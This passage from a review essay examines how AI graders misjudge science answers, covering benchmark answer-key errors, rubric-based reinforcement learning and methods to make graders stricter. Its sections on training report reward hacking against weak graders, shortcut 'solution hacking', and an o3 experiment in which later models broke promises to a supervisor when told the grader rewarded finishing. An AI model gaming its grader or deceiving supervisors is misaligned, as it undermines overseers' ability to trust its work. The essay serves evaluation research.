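Estimates of how common these faults are vary with the definition. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. The Yale-led team found benchmark errors in 86 of 202 questions, but they also counted ambiguous questions, and Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had already removed questions that didn't require several steps of reasoning. The Yale-led team also cites a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which concluded that about 30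 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The team reports that scores rose substantially after Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected the exam in *HLE-Verified*.

### Scores before and after

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. The first score covers 202 questions, and the second covers the 116 that remained after the team removed those with benchmark errors. With four attempts per question, the model went from 382 accepted answers out of 808 to 365 out of 464, so the score rose because there were fewer questions rather than because the grader accepted more answers.

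Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Faulty questions that it had passed stayed in the benchmark, which probably makes the corrected score somewhat too high. The team point out that the model's answer to a removed question was often correct and the reference answer was wrong.

CMT-Benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because specialists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one, and the same grader marked the answers before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 percent (122 of 200 answers accepted) to 87.2 percent (171 of 196). Some of the repaired questions may be easier because they now include assumptions that the model previously had to guess.

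On CritPt, the score rose from 32.3 percent on 70 problems to 87.5 percent on 54. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 82.6 percent on 56 of the 70 original problems when the team graded it against the reviewers' own solutions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 percent on the full set, so the choice of problems can't explain most of the gap. The official solutions aren't public, so the fault could lie in those solutions or in how the grader applied them.

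Under-credit can also affect models unequally. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5 percent before the corrections. Afterwards, they scored 90.2 and 89.9 percent. The program may have penalised GPT-5.6 Sol more for the way it writes formulas. Removing 13 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed also raised its score, but 13 is too few to explain the whole change.

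### Why the audit does not rule out over-credit

On the four benchmarks with counts of grader errors, the graders rejected the model's answers to 250 questions and accepted its answers to 252. The reviewers saw only the rejected answers, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted. A model grader also produced the corrected scores. Applying the correction formula to those scores would require that grader's false acceptance rate, which the audit did not measure.

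The audit also covers only final answers, which can be correct even when the reasoning is faulty, so its results are compatible with the evidence that model graders over-credit explanations. For example, a program can give zero for a correct rope tension while a model grader gives full marks to a fluent but wrong explanation about argon.

For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewers looked for problems in the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and in 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. The reviewers got the questions in one shuffled list and didn't know how the models had done.

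False rejections are also easier to notice than false acceptances. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a software benchmark's checking programs, of which 24 caused false rejections and only two caused false acceptances. The benchmark's developers had initially blamed the model in all but one case. Some of the imbalance may be real, but developers usually have a reason to investigate only when a check fails.

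### When the answer is better than the key

A model sometimes gives the correct answer when the specialist who wrote the answer key made a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it, in one run under each condition.

Chandra and colleagues had the agents turn their formulas into numbers to avoid the errors of a model grader. One problem asks how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a material. The researchers added values for the axion's mass and speed and the material's properties so that a program could check the result. The same method would have worked for the rope, since both formulas give 0.136 when *P* is 1. But using numbers doesn't fix an ambiguous question. After the final runs, the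 researchers discovered that two problems didn't specify a convention, and they widened the answer key to accept the agents' choices.

The graders initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct every time. Each error would have lowered Astra's score by 2 percentage points.

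Astra's one remaining failure is debatable. Astra had to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The intended equation contains fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem "unfair".

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical physics benchmark, gives rules for settling such disputes. When an answer disagrees with the reference solution, the scorers check both against the question. They look for errors in the question and the reference before blaming the model, and they apply any ruling to every model. One problem asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to *N* or to its logarithm. The scorers accepted either reading, as long as the answer stated which one it used and used it consistently.

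The rules are lenient about notation and method but strict about the argument. A correct formula gets no credit if the answer omits a derivation the question asked for. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, completed one of two requested derivations, only stated that the second gave the same result, and got zero for that part. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many disputes arose or whether people or models assigned the scores, so it is hard to judge how well the rules work in practice.

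Such rules become more important as models improve. Suppose a model answers a share *t* of questions correctly and a share *k* of the reference answers are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, wrong answers never match wrong references and the grader always follows the reference, then the share of rejections that are the reference's fault is

$$\frac{t\,k}{1 - t\,(1-k)}$$

If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, correct answers make up about 5 percent of rejections for a model that is right half the time, 49 percent for one that is right 95 percent of the time, and 83 percent for one that is right 99 percent of the time. A perfect model would score 95 percent.

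Wrong references also lower the scores of graders that recognise correct answers, as in the test by Lee and colleagues. But if graders could overrule the reference whenever an answer convinced them, persuasive wrong answers would also gain credit. Zhang and colleagues check both the answer and the reference against the question, so neither automatically takes priority.

That check starts only when the answer and the reference disagree, so an answer that contains the same mistake as the reference passes without review. This could happen more often as specialists use AI to write reference solutions, which some TheoPhysEval contributors did.

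## What happens when models are trained or ranked on these grades?

Developers also use grades as rewards to train models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kind of answer that earned a high grade. If a grader gives high grades to persuasive wrong answers, the model may learn to write more of them.

### From a grade to a reward

When a question has one checkable answer, the reward can be 1 for a match with the key and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this to open-ended questions by replacing the single check with a rubric. A common form of the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

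$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion *k*, and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not.

In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader scores them all. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

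With the made-up rubric for the argon question, the lenient grader gave the fluent wrong answer 8 points out of 10 and the clumsy correct one 4. In a group with four answers of each kind, the average is 6, so training would push the model towards the wrong explanation. The stricter grader gave the wrong answer 6 points, which is below the pass mark but still above the new group average of 5. The push would be just as strong, because the standard method divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group.

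The rubric provides no training signal when all the answers to a question earn the same score. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight of a model's answers got full marks on 41.2 percent of the questions at one stage of training. Its answers also increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for.

### Higher rewards without better answers

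Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, measured this in science and medicine. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 19,806 science questions and, separately, on 12,519 medical ones. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades weren't used in training.

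With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The reward and the panel's score stayed close together with the stronger grader.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. The table shows the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

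| Training grader | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend | 15–21%, no upward trend |

The rise could happen without the model getting better at fooling GPT-4o-mini. Once real improvement slows, grading errors make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the grader's error rate stays the same. The widening gap between the reward and the panel's score is therefore better evidence of reward hacking. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, also support that explanation. The model trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

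GPT-5.4 sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35 percent, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, such as a reason for a claim. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related concept or a mention of the right topic. Crediting the argon student for linking pressure to equilibrium is much the same mistake. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

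No specialists marked the trained models' answers. The three panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks, but all three could give persuasive text too much credit. If they do, the true over-credit is larger than the figures reported here.

A stronger grader also can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. In science, the trained model did better but still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons without the rubric.

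The rubrics probably contributed to this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 percent of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent were for being correct or leaving something out. As training continued, the answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. This is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

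*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) takes a more controlled approach by planting known biases in the grader. This makes it possible to see when a model in training starts to exploit a bias, which is hard when several unknown biases act at once.

### Why a grader needs retesting after training

Training can make a grader's old test results misleading. In the made-up example for the correction formula, half of a model's 100 answers are correct, and the grader passes 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so 60 percent of them pass, while the number of correct answers stays the same.

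| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers passed | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 75% |
| True share correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share correct, estimated with the old error rates | 50% | 75% |

Correcting the post-training pass rate of 75 percent with the old error rates gives (0.75 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), which is also 75 percent. This match is a coincidence of these numbers and doesn't confirm the pass rate. With the new false acceptance rate of 60 percent, the formula gives (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 50 percent again.

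The pass rate would also have risen from 60 to 75 percent if the grader had stayed the same and the model had learned to answer 75 questions correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the grader's error rates again, on answers from the trained model.

Specialists could provide these by marking a sample. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a cheaper check, in which a stronger model from a different family re-marks answers every 20 training steps. The check tracks the share of criteria that the training grader credits and the stronger model rejects. It misses errors that both graders make.

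### Right answers by shortcuts

Even a grader that checks final answers perfectly can reward bad reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the correct answer by a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search. They count a method as a shortcut only if it replaces a step the question is meant to test, bypasses the skill instead of using it in another legitimate way, and doesn't independently establish the answer.

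In one physics question, the task is to find the shape of a rope that has no natural length and stretches under its own weight. The model got stuck, wrote "let's recall known fact" and gave the correct answer, a parabola. It could have derived this in a few lines. Each piece of the rope stretches in proportion to the tension. The horizontal part of the tension is constant, so horizontal position changes linearly with the mass along the rope. The vertical part grows in proportion to the mass it supports, so height changes with the square of that mass.

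In a chemistry question, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 percent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked that the percentage matched. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87 percent) or the nitrate (77 percent), so it hadn't ruled them out.

To detect shortcuts, Ren and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the question and the solution but no reference answer. No model judged its own solutions, so the other two had to agree to flag one of those. The panel reviewed 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among answers credited as correct, the share flagged as shortcuts was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8.2 percent, and highest for the much older GPT-4.1, at 44.1 percent.

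PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each. The panel agreed with them 75.4 percent of the time, missing 39 percent of the shortcuts and flagging 17 percent of the sound solutions. These error rates alone don't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their figures are lower bounds, because at these rates the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30 percent of solutions really were shortcuts.

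The 17 percent is probably too high for ordinary solutions, because the sample deliberately included extra suspicious ones. An estimate that allows for this sampling, based on an earlier single-model detector, raised the rates from about 13 to 22 percent in physics and from 21 to 38 percent in chemistry. An undercount is therefore plausible, but that estimate covers all solutions by three models, not just the correct ones.

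The definition is also debatable in places. One of the main examples asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, searched nearby and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so multiplying the primes proves the answer. A flagged solution may therefore be well supported but not show the skill the question was meant to test.

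The problem seems to be smaller in physics. For the three models on the panel, only 5.2 percent of credited physics answers on a set of hard problems were flagged. Many physics shortcuts earned no credit because they relied on a guessed formula that was wrong.

Ren and colleagues also told these three models to avoid shortcuts and to decline any question they couldn't solve rigorously. The strictest instruction lowered accuracy across the three subjects from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 came from flagged solutions. In physics, however, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, and 5.8 of those points came from solutions that the panel considered sound.

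Model graders can miss a shortcut when it is presented as a derivation. In one mathematics solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The early detector accepted the claim, but an expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1867.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit a grader without being aware that it exists. Some models may also base their behaviour on what they believe the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models do this on coding and honesty tasks, not science questions.

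Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

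| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests about style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. The models' preferences changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents.

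The effect may not be universal. In a December 2026 blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji tried to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, and one failed replication isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and coauthors, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, a wider variety of tasks favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 10,000 training questions. A trick that works for only one kind of question can help on about 1,000 of them if there are 10 kinds, but on only about 10 if there are 1,000 kinds. Working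 out what the grader rewards can help on all 10,000 in either case.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Training on rubrics from many sciences could supply that variety, but neither the o3 experiments nor the toy model tested this.

### When rankings survive a biased grader

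A biased grader can still rank models correctly if it has the same bias towards all of them. As long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, a model with more correct answers gets a higher pass rate, apart from chance. But the gap in pass rates is smaller than the true gap. At the average acceptance rates from JUPE, 87.4 percent for correct answers and 70.3 percent for wrong ones, a true lead of 10 points becomes a lead of 1.7. If two models each answer 1,000 separately chosen questions and pass about 75 percent of them, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could easily reverse the order.

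The ranking can also be wrong when the bias differs between models. In the made-up training example, the trained model gets 50 percent right and passes 75 percent of the time. A rival might get 60 percent right but write less persuasive wrong answers, only 30 percent of which pass. It would pass 66 percent of the time overall and rank below the trained model.

Grading only the final answer can have the same effect if the aim is to compare reasoning. The next table lists four of the models Ren and colleagues studied, with their ranks among all 11.

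| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% (1st) | 38.0% (3rd) |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% (2nd) | 41.7% (1st) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% (4th) | 37.5% (4th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% (5th) | 40.4% (2nd) |

The new ranking isn't entirely fair either. Gemini was on the panel, so flagging one of its solutions required votes from both remaining judges, while the other models in the table could be flagged by two judges out of three.

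Rankings are least trustworthy when one of the models was trained on scores from the same grader that ranks it. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave its highest scores to versions from at or near the end of training, although the panel preferred earlier ones.

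## Which changes to grading reduce credit for unsupported explanations?

Warning graders about persuasive explanations had almost no effect in JUPE. More promising changes include checking results with a program before reading the prose, matching a solution step by step, training the grader on damaged answers, and letting it reason for longer or pass doubtful cases to a person. Most tests of these methods used other kinds of error, so their benefit for fluent but physically unsupported explanations is partly inferred.

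### Calculate first, then read

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combines a program with a model grader. The benchmark has 56 research tasks, written by 42 physicists and based on their own projects. An AI agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. A deterministic verifier compares the numbers with reference values. GPT-5.6 Sol, also working as an agent, then grades the attempt against a rubric. It can open the code, the output files and the log of what the first agent did, so unlike a grader that sees only the paper, it can check whether this evidence supports the paper's claims.

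The rubrics contain two kinds of criteria. *Blockers* are requirements that the task's author considers essential to its scientific validity, and an attempt either meets them or fails. The other criteria earn 0 points if the requirement is missing or wrong, 1 if the attempt partly meets it and 2 if it fully meets it. Each also has a weight from 1 to 10. An attempt that passes every numerical test and every blocker gets the score

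$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion *i* and $s_i$ is its points. Any other attempt gets zero. For example, an attempt that fully meets a criterion of weight 8 and partly meets one of weight 2 scores (8 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(2 × 10), or 90 percent, but a single failed blocker would reduce that to nothing. If the argon rubric had a blocker requiring the answer to base its conclusion on the partial pressures of the reacting gases, the fluent wrong answer would drop from 8 points to zero.

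The blockers reject many attempts that a benchmark checking only the numbers would have credited. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 22 models, passed all the numerical tests in 77 of its 168 attempts, but only 46 of those also passed the blockers. For Gemini 4 Argon, the counts were 53 and 14. But some blocked attempts contained no bad physics. In a task on glass, for example, GPT-6 Astra passed the numerical tests every time but left out a comparison of two models that the task required.

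One failed attempt by GPT-6 Astra is closer to the problem of unsupported explanations. The task was about how laser noise causes errors in a quantum gate between atoms. Astra's numbers passed every test, but its only justification for its answer was that a feedback loop made the laser's noise look smaller than it was. Its own data contradicted that explanation, and a blocker stopped the attempt from passing. The case is somewhat ambiguous because the human reviewers also gave the attempt a "false negative" label in brackets without explaining why.

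Blockers catch only the faults that someone anticipated. Another attempt at the laser task passed without identifying the real cause of the extra errors, a peak in the noise near the limit of the feedback loop's speed. In a task on a line-shaped defect in a magnetic model, all three of Astra's attempts passed even though the reviewers labelled the physics as wrong. Astra had found several fixed points, which are states that look the same at every scale, but failed to identify which were physically relevant.

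### Human checks on the blockers

The task authors and a team of physicists reviewed all 168 attempts that GPT-6 Astra made at one reasoning setting in the first round. They concluded that nine of the 143 failures should have been passes, which would raise the pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 percent. They traced eight of these errors to problems in the task, such as an unclear instruction or too tight a tolerance, and one to the reviewer agent. They didn't change any of the 25 passes to failures. This is encouraging, but the review was mainly meant to explain failures, so it is a weaker test for over-credit.

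You and your colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade papers and reports that the task authors supplied as reference material. These averaged 96.2 percent on the weighted criteria, but of the 20 documents with at least one applicable blocker, 3 failed one. Some blockers may therefore be too strict or require something that a good paper can reasonably leave out.

A second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, mostly agreed with Sol. They gave the same verdict on 48 of the 53 GPT-6 Astra attempts that had passed the numerical tests (kappa 0.81) and on 58 of 67 attempts by Opus 5.5 itself. In 8 of the 9 disagreements over Opus's own attempts, Opus passed the attempt and Sol failed it. Nobody established which grader was right in those cases, but the pattern is a good reason not to let a model grade its own work.

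The main drawback is the specialist time required. The team accepted only 56 of 182 submitted tasks, and it aimed to have every task reviewed by an expert in a related field. Contributors also had to run strong agents at least three times and study the failures before a task could be approved. The later review still found faults that the team had to fix. The approach also requires a numerical result that a program can check, and short conceptual questions often don't have one.

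### Follow the formulas

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to check the steps as well as the result. It represents each reference solution as a graph of formulas, with arrows from each formula to the ones that depend on it. A graph for the rope problem in the PHYBench audit could have five formulas. In this table, *N* is the force between the top ball and each lower one, and *θ* is the angle between that force and the vertical.

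| Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. cos *θ* = √(2/3) | – |
| 2. 3*N* cos *θ* = *P* | – |
| 3. √3 *T* = *N* sin *θ* | – |
| 4. *N* = *P*/√6 | 1, 2 |
| 5. *T* = *P*/(3√6) | 1, 3, 4 |

When a student's formula matches one in the graph, the program also gives credit for everything that the formula depends on. The score is the share of the graph that this covers:

$$S = \frac{|M \cup \mathrm{Anc}(M)|}{|F|}$$

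Here *F* is the set of formulas in the graph, *M* is the set that the student's work matches, and Anc(*M*) is the set of prerequisites for the formulas in *M*. If a student writes only *N* = *P*/√6 and then gives the wrong tension, the student matches formula 4 and also gets credit for its prerequisites, formulas 1 and 2, for a score of 3/5. Counting only the written match would give 1/5, which is harsh on someone who skips routine steps. Crediting every earlier formula in the list would give 4/5, which is too generous because the student never used formula 3.

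To decide whether two formulas match, the program first rewrites constants, variables and units in a standard form. It then gives random values to all the variables except one, solves both formulas for the remaining variable and compares the solutions, repeating this several times with different values. The two ways of writing the rope's tension should therefore match. However, the program rejected most of the correct answers in the Yale-led audit.

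To test the scores against human judgement, Zhao and colleagues had two experts mark each of 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. They measured rank-order agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.346 for the formula graph, 0.294 for a model grader that only passed or failed each answer, and 0.213 for an earlier method in which a model scored the steps. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 for each figure, so the formula graph's lead of 0.05 over the pass/fail grader could easily be due to chance. All three methods' rankings differed substantially from the experts'.

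A formula graph takes little work to use once it exists. Language models build the graphs, with automatic checks on the result, and a program does the scoring. But the method can over-credit bad reasoning, because a correct final formula earns full marks by itself. Every formula in the graph leads to a final answer, so a student who guesses *T* = *P*/(3√6) gets credit for all five formulas. Zhao and colleagues prove that their score is the only one that satisfies certain conditions, but one condition is that a correct formula justifies credit for its prerequisites. That condition fails when the student has guessed the formula or reached it by a false argument. The method also doesn't deduct marks for extra formulas that are wrong.

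The method can't assess most verbal explanations, because its program extracts formulas and ignores the words around them. The fluent wrong answer about argon and the clumsy correct one would both score zero, as neither contains a formula. If the wrong answer included a correct formula for *Q* alongside the verbal claim that the rise in total pressure shifts the equilibrium, it would get credit for *Q* and lose nothing for the claim. The method works best alongside a grader that reads the explanation, when a high score from one can't offset a failure found by the other.

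### Train the grader on damaged answers

Training could make a grader less willing to give high marks. D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) tried this in *YESciEval*, using answers that summarise the abstracts of several scientific papers. One set of 348 questions covers 33 research fields, including physics (28 questions), chemistry (17), and materials science and engineering (12). Another set has 73 biomedical questions.

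The researchers damaged the answers in two ways, one subtle and one extreme, for each of nine criteria, such as correctness, coherence and conciseness. For correctness, the subtle version adds a sentence from another answer in the same field, and the extreme version adds a sentence from a sports report. For example, the extreme version of an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean ends with a sentence about the United States beating France at basketball.

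The grader was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now very old. D'Souza and colleagues first trained it to imitate gradings of undamaged answers by four models, including itself. They then trained it on pairs of gradings to prefer the better one. For a damaged answer, a good grading gave 1 out of 5 if the damage was extreme and no more than 3 if it was subtle. The table shows average marks for correctness on the multidisciplinary questions, combined across answers from four models.

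| Version of the grader | Undamaged | Related sentence added | Sports sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Trained to imitate gradings of undamaged answers | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Then trained on damaged answers only | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Then trained on both damaged and undamaged answers | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The original grader took off little more than half a mark for the basketball sentence. Three much larger models were only slightly stricter, giving averages of 3.8 to 4.1. Training the small model to imitate gradings of undamaged answers made it even more generous, probably because nearly all of those gradings were high. Training on damaged answers alone then made it too harsh, and it never gave good answers more than about 3. Only training on a mixture of the two produced a grader that gave high marks to undamaged answers and low marks to damaged ones.

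The method is probably less effective than these numbers suggest. The training and test answers contain the same kinds of damage, and the extreme sentences came from very few sources, so the grader may have learned to recognise the inserted text. A test that inserted no text supports this explanation. When D'Souza and colleagues shuffled all the sentences in an answer, the target score for cohesion was 1 out of 5, but the trained grader still gave it 4.5, down from 4.9 before training.

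The target scores are also questionable. In the rubric, a 1 for correctness is only for answers that consistently misrepresent the sources, so an accurate summary with one irrelevant sentence doesn't deserve it. The related sentence in the subtle version may even be true. Specialists didn't set these scores, so the training could teach a grader to give too little credit to good answers that contain a stray remark.

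A fluent explanation with a false mechanism has no stray remark for the grader to notice. Training a grader to catch one would require answers in which the central claim is wrong and everything else fits, each paired with a correct answer in the same style. Producing these pairs would be harder than the computing. D'Souza and colleagues needed only two high-end graphics processors for the final stage of training, and they could produce their damaged answers easily with simple rules and a language model. For plausible errors in physics, people who know the physics would have to check the answers.

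### Let the grader reason for longer

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The models chose the better of two replies, and each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, in three of the four categories, along with the average computing used across all four.

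| Method | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1× |
| Verdict only, with a rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| Verdict only, with a reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| Verdict only, combining several runs | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3× |
| Verdict only, with seven graded examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |
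| Thinking mode | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

Graders did much better on reasoning questions in thinking mode, which cost much less than adding examples. A rubric was more effective for safety, where the grader has to apply a specific policy, such as not refusing a harmless request. Combining several runs without reasoning hardly helped, which suggests that most mistakes were not random.

In a bias test relevant to fluent wrong answers, Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse reply to questions with verifiable answers, then measured how consistent the verdicts were. On reasoning questions, consistency was 88 percent without thinking and 95 percent with it. On hard chat questions, it rose from 59 to 72 percent, so padding still had a considerable effect.

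None of the four categories tests scientific explanations, and the evidence from tasks closer to science is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning only partly reduced the influence of explanations in JUPE, and Gemini 3 Pro marked school mathematics less accurately when it had to verify every step first. Longer reasoning also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. In thinking mode, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 47 percent of the hard chat questions right, while guessing would give about 50 percent.

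### Let the grader decline to decide

A grading system can send an answer to a person when the grade is uncertain. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B grade each short answer ten times and accepted a verdict only if enough of the runs agreed. The answers were students' responses to science questions, so the method was at least tested on real scientific mistakes.

With two labels, correct and incorrect, the model graded 98.2 percent of the answers under the loosest rule and was right on 77.4 percent of those. The strictest rule required 95 percent agreement, so all ten runs had to agree. Under that rule, the model graded 85.6 percent of the answers and was right on 81.1 percent of those.

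Out of 1,000 answers, the loose rule leaves about 222 wrong verdicts and the strict rule about 162. The strict rule sends another 126 answers to a person, which is a good use of that person's time because the model would have graded nearly half of them (around 60) wrongly. But most of the errors remain, and almost one in five of the unanimous verdicts was wrong. The trade-off was worse with five labels, where accuracy rose only from 59.3 to 64.1 percent while the share of answers that the model graded fell from 92.8 to 54 percent.

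Running the same grader repeatedly can reveal uncertainty, but not a mistake it makes every time. If a model always applies the false rule that higher total pressure shifts an equilibrium, it will accept the argon answer in all ten runs and never flag it for review. Durham's committee of five different models had a similar weakness, because the spread of its marks did not reveal errors that all five shared.

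Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with fixed text, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct, and the model rejected more than 90 percent of these. But when the answer was only the word "solution", the model sometimes used the reference answer to fill in a correct justification and then gave the student credit for it. The study didn't test fluent wrong explanations.

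### Plant wrong answers and count how many pass

With any grading method, benchmark builders can measure over-credit directly by planting wrong answers among those to be graded. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a partial precedent, describes software that generates altered versions of existing answers, validates them, has the grader mark them and reports where it fails. Some changes, such as making a correct answer incorrect, should reverse the grader's verdict, while others, such as paraphrasing or reformatting, should not.

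For scientific explanations, specialists should write the wrong answers or at least check them closely. Each wrong answer should read well but make a false central claim of a kind that occurs in the field. It might apply a real rule where it doesn't hold (as the argon answer does), leave a necessary factor out of a calculation, or reach the right product by a reaction mechanism that the evidence rules out. A second specialist, who doesn't know which answers are meant to be wrong, should then judge them. If the two specialists disagree about an answer, the question may be ambiguous and the answer is better left out.

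The set also needs correct answers, because otherwise a grader that rejects everything would look perfect. Some should match the wrong answers in length and style, so that the grader can't use polish to tell them apart. Others should be clumsily written, to show whether the grader takes off marks for weak writing. Adding a copy of each wrong answer with its explanation removed lets researchers measure how much of the over-credit comes from the explanation, as Cai and colleagues did in JUPE.

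The grader's builders should mix these answers with ordinary ones and grade them all with the same prompt, rubric and reference answer as in normal use. They should then report the share of wrong answers that pass separately from the share of correct answers that pass. If the grader gives points, they should also report the average mark for each group, because a wrong answer can get far too much credit and still miss the pass mark.

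A modest number of planted answers leaves a wide margin of error. One standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

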